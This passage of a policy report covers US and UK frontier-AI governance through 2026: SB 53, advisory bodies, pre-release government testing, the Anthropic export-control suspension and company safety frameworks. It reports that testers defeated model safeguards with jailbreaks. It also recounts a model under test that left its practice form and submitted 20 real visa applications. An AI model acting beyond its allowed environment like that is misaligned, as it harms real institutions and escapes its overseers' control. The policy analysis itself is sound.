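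Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) notes that the law states that it draws on the Working Group's principles. Singer was a lead writer of the group's report, so he is well informed about the connection but not a disinterested judge of it. Comparing the report with both bills gives a more independent check.

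| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Working Group, June 2025 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Recommended disclosure of safety practices | Required |
| Incident reports to the state | Required within 72 hours | Recommended | Required, normally within 15 days |
| Whistleblower protection | Required | Recommended | Required for staff who deal with safety risks |
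| Outside checks | Yearly audits from 2026 | Recommended outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers | No audits; developers describe the role of any outside evaluators |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | Absent |

SB 1047 already contained all of these measures in some form, but the Working Group helped decide which ones came back after the veto. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, introduced SB 53 early in 2025 with protections for whistleblowers. In July, about three weeks after the group's final report, he added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The requirement for a shutdown mechanism, which the group had not supported, did not return. Neither did a rule that cloud companies must check their customers' identity, another part of SB 1047 that Singer and Phillips-Robins list among its controversial features.

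The legislature did not follow all of the experts' advice. Wiener's July version of the bill included outside audits, in line with the group's support for independent evaluation, but legislators removed them before the final vote. They also narrowed the reporting requirement to incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, or in which a model's deceptive behaviour materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

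The group had advised against relying on a developer's general size to decide which companies to cover. It preferred the computing power used to train a model, ideally combined with other measures. SB 53 uses a computing power threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but applies most of its duties only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. This protects smaller companies from the cost of compliance, however capable their models are. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether these thresholds need to change.

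California is a fairly good example of expert advice changing a bill, but the reasons may have been more political than scientific. Newsom had commissioned the report and could veto the next bill as he had vetoed the last, so Wiener could read the recommendations as a guide to what the governor would sign. The measures that survived were also the cheaper ones for companies, and the audits did not survive even though the experts supported them.

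### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts. Most of the writers came from outside the AI industry.

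The experts assess evidence and do not recommend policies. This makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to take part, but it also means the report contains no clauses that legislators can copy into law. The report provides a shared vocabulary by sorting the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as the effects on jobs. It also assesses the evidence on each danger, setting out what researchers know and where they disagree.

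The report's clearest influence on a law was in California. The Working Group cited the 2025 edition and used its three categories of risk, and SB 53 then drew on the Working Group. The report may also have influenced the EU Code of Practice, since Bengio also chaired one of the groups of experts who drafted it. A person who works on both documents can carry ideas between them without citing anything, so this kind of influence is plausible but hard to measure.

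The evidence that company practice shaped the report is stronger than the evidence of influence in the other direction. The 2026 edition counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and describes the frameworks' contents. This lets a civil servant in a country without a large AI company learn about the industry's methods from a source the industry does not control. When OpenAI credited outside influences on parts of its own 2025 framework, it named two other companies, Anthropic and Meta. There seems to be no systematic count of how often companies or governments cite the report, and a citation would be weak evidence of influence, because a company can cite an assessment of a risk to support a safeguard it had already chosen.

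Government support is also uneven. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, declined to back the 2026 edition. The report doesn't recommend any decisions, but it has made some positions harder to defend. An official who claims that experts see no evidence of AI helping with cyberattacks now has to explain away a document that dozens of governments helped commission.

### The Homeland Security board

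President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Homeland Security to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. The order used a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt such committees from the usual rules on balance and openness. The department named 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen were company chief executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The others were mostly public officials, academics and civil rights advocates.

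The board was supposed to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, pipelines and airports. This partly explains why its members included the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, who have practical knowledge of airports and pipelines that a professor may lack. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers were to test their models for dangerous capabilities, design them with security in mind and support independent assessments of the riskiest models.

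Eight of the thirteen company heads led businesses that had signed the 2023 White House commitments (or, in Amazon's case, led its cloud division). Those commitments already covered red-teaming and security, so the advice on AI developers seems mostly to ratify what these companies had already agreed to do. The division of labour was more original. An electricity company that buys a model needs to know which checks the developer has made and which it must make itself.

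The framework had little time to affect anything. On 20 January 2025, less than ten weeks after its publication, President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department ended the memberships of its advisory committees, including the board, even though its members were some of the most powerful people in the industry. An advisory body that depends on an executive order can end when a new president takes office, whereas the EU and California had written their experts' advice into statute.

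### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House Accord. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group is to coordinate federal policy and consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

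Trump's announcement gave the group no deadline and no stated authority, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted. The group adopted a charter that set a deadline at its first meeting on 15 October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the 120-day deadline from that meeting, so the report to the president is due on 12 February 2027.

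As a group, the Force can only advise and coordinate, but its leaders have powers of their own. Unlike an ordinary advisory committee, it has some members who can act without having to persuade an agency first. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reported that Clayton told CNBC the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, and Ferguson runs the FTC. The Justice Department has since announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force, which coordinates the department's own investigations and acts as its contact with the Force, as Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains.

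#### Who judges the evidence

The reported members include no serving AI executive. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and lists the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force's leaders asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to assess the risks to cybersecurity and biosecurity, as well as "model control and accountability". Sacks, who co-chairs the council, will lead the study.

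Industry dominates that council. Trump named its first 13 members in March 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang, according to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*. R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) found only one academic among them, the physicist John Martinis, who also co-founded a quantum computing company. The White House can appoint up to 24 members, so the balance may have changed since.

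Members with a financial stake can still be right about biosecurity, and they have access to knowledge that the government lacks. Their stake matters more on model control and accountability, which concerns how much blame a developer should bear when its model misbehaves. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the Accord for their companies, and a working group of the Force is overseeing how companies carry it out. The Force has also promised to consult consumer and civil liberties groups, but this gives them less influence than writing the assessment would.

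#### Reporting incidents

The Force's first practical task was to decide what developers should tell the government when a model does something dangerous. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model being tested on a practice copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes what followed. The Force announced that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and at its first meeting it assigned Michael to design a reporting process. One day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during training.

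Agencies rarely write joint technical guidance in a day, so they had probably begun this guidance before the Force first met. At most, the Force gave their work more political weight.

The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it is still unclear whether reporting will become a legal duty. Under its charter, the Force is reportedly to consider whether the law should require laboratories to report security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards to the government. The White House account of the first meeting mentioned no discussion of new laws. Two days after that meeting, Clayton cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

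Even a voluntary federal standard could have legal effects in California. Under SB 53, the state's emergency services office may accept reports made under federal rules or guidance if it finds the federal standard similar to the state's. A federal process could also cover more incidents. The visa applications injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, so they probably would not have met California's high threshold for reporting, but a federal system for breaches and hacks could easily include them.

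By its 12 November meeting, the task force was talking more about incentives. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael reported progress on national reporting standards, and members discussed how infrastructure companies could disclose that they had been attacked without fear of legal consequences.

Accounts differ on who would receive liability relief. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, describes a recommendation that agencies limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies will report them. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. Relief would encourage both a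 hospital that was broken into and the developer whose model broke in to report the attack, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to prevent the next one. CNA's account of the meeting better fits the narrower version, in which relief goes to the companies attacked.

Two Democratic members of Congress have criticised the Force on other grounds. Lori Trahan objected that it lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. The fate of the Homeland Security board gives Trahan's objection some weight. Clayton has in mind a more hopeful precedent, in which the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out risk models with the financial industry. But those agencies could impose requirements if the talks failed.

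Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI before his advisers started work. If they recommend voluntary reporting in February, it will be hard to tell their advice from his existing policy. Recommending a legal duty to report would be much better evidence of their independence, especially if Trump then asked Congress to enact it.

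## Partnerships for testing models before release

In a testing partnership, a government institute examines AI models itself, whereas an advisory body mostly has to rely on what others report about them. The company gives the institute access to a model, often before release, and may lend engineers to answer questions. The institute contributes expertise in fields such as biology and hacking. Its testers may also hold security clearances, which let them look for dangers a company would not know about, such as an attack method a hostile state is secretly developing. The company also gains credibility, because customers and legislators are more likely to believe a government's tests than a developer's tests of its own product.

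Companies have more leverage than government institutes in these partnerships. A company can release a model without government testing, but an institute cannot test a model before release unless the company cooperates.

### The course of a test

In autumn 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had much more influence over some steps than others.

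| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | What an institute can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Anthropic and the US institute signed one in August | It can refuse poor terms but cannot make a company sign |
| Access | Anthropic opened the model to both institutes for a limited period | Nothing beyond what the company has agreed to |
| Evaluation | Testers measured the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards | The questions, the methods and the scoring |
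| Private findings | The institutes gave Anthropic their results | What to tell the company, and whether to warn other officials |
| Changes to safeguards | Anthropic decided what to change | Nothing, though it can give advice |
| Release | Anthropic released the model on 22 October | Nothing |
| Published summary | The institutes published one on 19 November | What to write, within the limits of confidentiality and security |

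The access a company gives testers largely determines what they can find. A model may refuse a question it could answer, and testers who see only the refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked the answer. If the company supplies a version without safeguards, testers can measure the ability directly. They then need the version with safeguards to find out how easily a user could access that ability.

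Four weeks after customers began using the model, the institutes reported in their summary that publicly known methods had defeated its built-in safeguards in most cases.

The institute's findings can still lead a company to change its safeguards, even though the institute cannot insist on it. In September 2025 Anthropic described a series of tests on its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous answers. It had given both institutes access to successive versions, and the testers found a way of disguising harmful requests that worked across many subjects. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to deal with the whole family of attacks instead of blocking only that method. OpenAI reported the same month that it had taken one business day to fix flaws that the US institute had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user.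 Both accounts come from the companies, which benefit from looking responsive, but in both the companies also admit to weaknesses they had missed.

### The British and American institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Leading companies agreed at the summit that governments should be able to test their models before release, but *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most had not yet let the institute do so. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, which would concentrate on crime and national security and no longer study bias or freedom of speech. The government also signed wider partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that year, and each agreement provided for work with the institute.

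The American institute also dates from November 2023. The Commerce Department placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and standards and has almost no regulatory power. The institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "Safety" from the name. Its new mission emphasised threats to national security, the assessment of foreign models and resistance to burdensome foreign regulation.

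The partnerships continued after the change of mission. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated the two older agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

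CAISI then lost much of its capacity to act as an independent tester. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (the story appeared in Spanish in El Comercio as *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*). The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after an order that, according to Crowell & Moring, told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

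The Associated Press put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* put it at $15 million and cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the centre needed $84 million a year to carry out its part of the administration's AI plan. Either figure is very little for examining products that companies spend billions building. The centre no longer publishes its findings, so the public learns about its tests mainly from the companies whose models it examined.

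### The executive order of 2 June 2026

In spring 2026, new models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which alarmed officials in Washington. President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI cyber threats on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked parts of the text. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

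The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, would use it to decide which models were "covered frontier models". The order bases this designation on cyber capabilities alone, so a model that excelled only at designing pathogens would not qualify.

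The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model in development was covered. If it was, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, the partners are expected to use their early access to strengthen critical infrastructure, presumably by finding flaws before attackers do.

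Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes this as access for 30 days before deployment, which is slightly misleading. Thirty days is the maximum, so giving the government two days would also fit the wording. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. The order also does not require the company to wait for results or act on them.

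The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory system of licensing or preclearance. This only prevents officials from citing that section as their authority for such a system. A later section preserves all the powers that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the signing.

### The suspension of Anthropic's models

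On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch, and that none had found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that opens up a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

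On 12 June Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model in the United States or abroad. It could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. On its face, the order also applied to the British institute's non-American staff, who had just helped test Fable.

The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Export controls can restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners even inside the United States. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters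 to companies exporting chips to China, but it had never used them this broadly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners. They had found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work. Less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to play down the finding, but outsiders with the Amazon report could check its claim by running the same tests on models already on the market.

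Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extremely strong. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work, so if Anthropic was right about the original risk, its customers got a slightly worse product and very little added safety. If Anthropic was wrong, the government caught a weakness that weeks of testing before release had missed.

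The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) describes a letter from Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

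Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, computing power for government research, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. It described these commitments partly as continuing nearly two years of cooperation, so the suspension was probably not the only reason for them.

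### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI was about to launch its GPT-5.6 models while Anthropic's were still restricted, and it showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch. At the government's request, it limited the initial release on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the models from other users, including people who defend computer systems.

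Accounts of the government's role in choosing customers differ slightly. OpenAI said it sent names to the government, which gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved customers one by one, and called this the first American frontier launch with an access list managed by the government. The June order had said developers would be able to choose trusted partners jointly with the government, but only under a framework that did not yet exist.

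Meanwhile, CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would make the models generally available two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing a source, that the administration had approved the release. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted", and that companies alone decided when and how to release their models.

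The most powerful of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. It had found flaws in two browsers but had not turned them into a complete attack without help. The framework therefore permitted a release with the safeguards required for a High model, while the government wanted more caution. The two sides disagreed about how much risk to accept, even though they were assessing the same model and possibly had much the same test results.

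### Whether cooperation was still voluntary

Anthropic chose to let the government test Fable before release, but a legal order later forced it to withdraw the model. Its later commitments are harder to classify as voluntary or compulsory. Anthropic made them while the controls were in force, and Lutnick's letter allows the department to restore the controls if the company breaks its commitments. Even if Anthropic would have been willing to make these commitments anyway, they are not voluntary in the usual sense, because it would risk losing its main product by abandoning them.

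OpenAI faced no known order, and there is no public evidence that officials threatened one. It also gave its own reasons for a gradual release, since benchmarks cannot capture every way people might misuse a model. But OpenAI received the request while its closest rival's best models were under restriction, and a company can hardly ignore the possibility that an official who has just used a compulsory power elsewhere will use it again. OpenAI said publicly that it disliked the arrangement but accepted it as the quickest way to a general release, which suggests that it thought refusing would be slower or riskier.

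Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told *Fortune* that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, also saw an informal licensing system without consistent rules. Unlike an ordinary licensing system, this one had no published criteria and no appeal, so a company could not know in advance what would be enough for approval. An official could also use such a system to favour one company over another. Just Security noted speculation that the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

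The restrictions were at least short, lasting 18 days for Anthropic and 13 for OpenAI's limited preview. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained about the process in June but called it "very productive" after it ended. Axios also quotes Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, who thought setting rules for powerful models was right in the circumstances, but earlier legislation should have made the improvisation unnecessary.

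Testing remained legally voluntary, but in June and July 2026 a company with one of the most capable models could not safely assume that it was free to release it without the government's agreement. Anthropic argued in its 12 June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. The White House said it did not want this legal power, but the Commerce Department was already exercising a less predictable version of it.

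The voluntary framework that the June order called for has done little to clarify the process. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the framework's completion at the start of August, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had still not released it. So outsiders could not check whether a developer had followed it.

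### Access, goodwill and method

Critics of testing partnerships doubt that they give an institute enough access. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose writers include former senior AI officials from the NSA and NIST, points out that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A developer could submit its safest model and keep a riskier one for internal use, or change a model after submitting it. Meta is missing from both the 2024 and 2026 announcements of American agreements.

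Companies have given CAISI unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which suggests that they want more than a flattering result. But NIST says only that they "frequently" remove the safeguards, and the public does not know in which cases they leave them on.

The institute's dependence on companies' goodwill could also affect what it reports. If it publishes a harsh assessment of a company's model, the company may offer less access next time, so staff have a reason to be tactful even when nobody asks them to be. Companies also depend on the institute because they want its endorsement and its knowledge of secret threats. After June 2026, they also had reason to fear what the government might do without reassuring test results.

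That fear may make companies more willing to submit their models but less willing to be frank. CAISI belongs to the department that suspended Anthropic's models, so an engineer who shows CAISI's testers an embarrassing weakness may now wonder whether the information will lead to a repair or to an export control order. There is no evidence that CAISI's findings caused the June suspension, and Anthropic responded to the suspension by promising more disclosure. Still, companies will tell a tester different things if it can pass information to an enforcer, so any system that combines the two roles needs rules about what happens to the findings.

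A more basic difficulty is that there is no agreed method for testing models. The Council on Foreign Relations article argues that the science of assessing frontier models is not settled. Models become too capable for the benchmarks, testers seldom report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate for today's version may not apply to next month's. One source told Axios that a shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak is might have prevented the export controls on Anthropic.

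Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic hopes that it will give companies and governments consistent terms for discussing the risk. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
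- How easily can others find or obtain the technique?

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. The scale would have given the two sides something specific to argue about in June. It might not have settled the argument, because officials could accept every score and still want to suspend a model at a level the developer considers tolerable. Anthropic proposed the scale just after a dispute in which the scale would have helped its case, which is a good reason for others to revise it.

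The NSA's classified benchmarks could provide a more consistent measure of cyber capabilities, but outsiders cannot examine them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is needed. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a detailed test of whether a model can attack a power grid would help an attacker. The government could still safely publish how often it tests, what kinds of ability it measures and how it handles disagreements.

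Google DeepMind's chief executive has proposed moving the tests to an industry-funded body, but two members of Congress want to give the government a legal right to conduct them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Before releasing a model covered by the act, developers would have to give it to the NSA with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30. In general, a company could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations.

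The bill would give the government power over access, changes to safeguards and release, three steps over which testing institutes now have none. The weakness of the method would also matter more, because a mistaken result could keep a harmless product off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. If the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, so the protection would depend on whether the NSA had enough qualified staff. Gottheimer and Lawler have little time, because the bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027.

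## Company safety practice written into law

California's SB 53, the first American law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which several of them were already doing. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, two years before California made them compulsory. New York then adapted California's text. The Gottheimer-Lawler bill would instead have the government test models itself.

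### How the framework spread between companies

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy was the first company policy of its kind. The evaluation team that later became METR had helped to develop the concept. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, an idea taken from the biosafety levels in US government guidance for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Level 2 covered the models of the time. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for level 3 every time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold, and to pause training if the safeguards for that level were not ready.

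The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading companies to describe their policies in the nine areas listed in its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The first area, "responsible capability scaling", has almost the same name as Anthropic's policy. Six others match promises that companies had made to the White House in July, such as red-teaming and protecting model weights. The government added misuse monitoring and controls on training data, and left out the pledge to use AI on problems like climate change. The seven companies that answered were the original White House signatories. The request had no legal force, but a company without a scaling policy now had to write something under "responsible capability scaling". In October, OpenAI announced that it was developing a "risk-informed development policy".

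OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It kept Anthropic's rising levels and the principle that safeguards must keep pace with abilities. It scored four dangers separately, each before and after safeguards. OpenAI dropped one of the four, persuasion, in 2025. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework that kept the thresholds and added separate scales for protecting a model's weights and for controlling its use. Its consequences were looser than Anthropic's, because halting work was only one option if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

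In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this kind of imitation a "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Amodei argues that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

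The main reason to doubt this account is that governments were pressing for the same thing at the same time. OpenAI's framework came after the British request, and Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul summit, where companies promised governments they would write such frameworks. Either company may have been worried about losing recruits, but the timing fits political pressure at least as well. Another reason for doubt is that Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices to fit in there, which would give its rivals an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about those practices.

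### What California took from the companies

The California legislature openly drew on company practice when it wrote SB 53. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it credited the major developers with making safety frameworks "an industry best practice". It added that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public.

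The statute lists ten topics that a framework must address. Company documents already commonly covered most of them, including capability thresholds, safeguards tied to them, security for model weights, and internal governance. A framework must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risks from models that only its own staff use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

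The legislature's most important addition was a duty to comply with the framework. It also prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and required each new model to come with a report summarising the company's risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, though they may choose another reasonable schedule.

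The legislature left out the core and most demanding part of Anthropic's 2023 policy, the conditions for halting development. None of the ten topics covers such conditions. A company must explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but it can comply without naming any circumstances in which it would stop development.

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists three advocacy groups, and no AI companies, as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the final version and noted that its practices already largely met the requirements, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. Brookings finds that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do, and so puts competitors on equal terms. That description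 is accurate about the content of the companies' safety frameworks but understates the change in their legal status, because before 2026 a company could abandon its framework on the day of a launch without breaking any law written to prevent that.

### Making a company follow its own plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003) call this approach management-based regulation. They classify rules by the stage of a company's work at which the government intervenes. A technology-based rule requires a specific action, such as installing a certain kind of filter on a model's answers. A performance-based rule requires a result, such as that no more than one attempt in 50,000 gets past the safeguards. A management-based rule applies at the planning stage and requires the company to study its own risks and decide how to control them.

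Coglianese and Lazer argue that this works best when companies differ too much for one technique to suit them all and the government has trouble measuring the result. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because a regulator cannot judge a safeguard against catastrophe by how many catastrophes occur. It less clearly meets the first, because there are only a few frontier developers and they use similar methods. But those methods change so quickly that a rule requiring one technique would soon be out of date.

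Food safety is one of their main examples. A cannery finds the steps where bacteria could survive, sets a temperature for each and keeps records. An inspector can read the records and test the food. There is evidence that plans of this kind change what companies do. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 industrial plants after 14 US states had adopted planning rules for toxic chemicals, and found that plants under the rules cut their releases more than other plants did. But those plants also had to report their releases in pounds. California has no comparable number for the danger of an AI model, so it will be much harder to tell whether its law is working.

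Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a stricter arrangement, enforced self-regulation, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Each company writes its own rules, and an agency approves them or sends them back for improvement. The company's compliance staff police the rules, and the state punishes violations. Under SB 53, companies also write their own rules and the state punishes violations, but no agency approves the rules. Approval matters because a company that can be fined for breaking its rules has a good reason to write rules it will never break. Singer and Phillips-Robins confirm that the law binds a company to the framework it writes but specifies no standards or methods for that framework.

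#### A company that breaks its framework

Suppose a developer called Birch earns $20 billion a year. Its framework promises that outside experts will spend four weeks trying to defeat a model's safeguards before every release. When a rival announces a launch, Birch releases its new model after one week of testing, and nobody is hurt.

Birch has violated SB 53, even though the law doesn't require four weeks of testing and the model did no harm. California's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. When it releases the model, Birch must also publish a report covering the role of outside evaluators and the steps it took to follow its framework. Reporting four weeks of testing would be a false statement and a second violation, while reporting one week would give the attorney general evidence of the first. The law excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in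 good faith, but that would hardly help a company that knew when its testers started.

The fine is very small for a company of this size. Birch earns $1 million about every 26 minutes, so launching one day earlier could easily cover it. Bad publicity and the loss of careful customers might cost Birch more than the fine.

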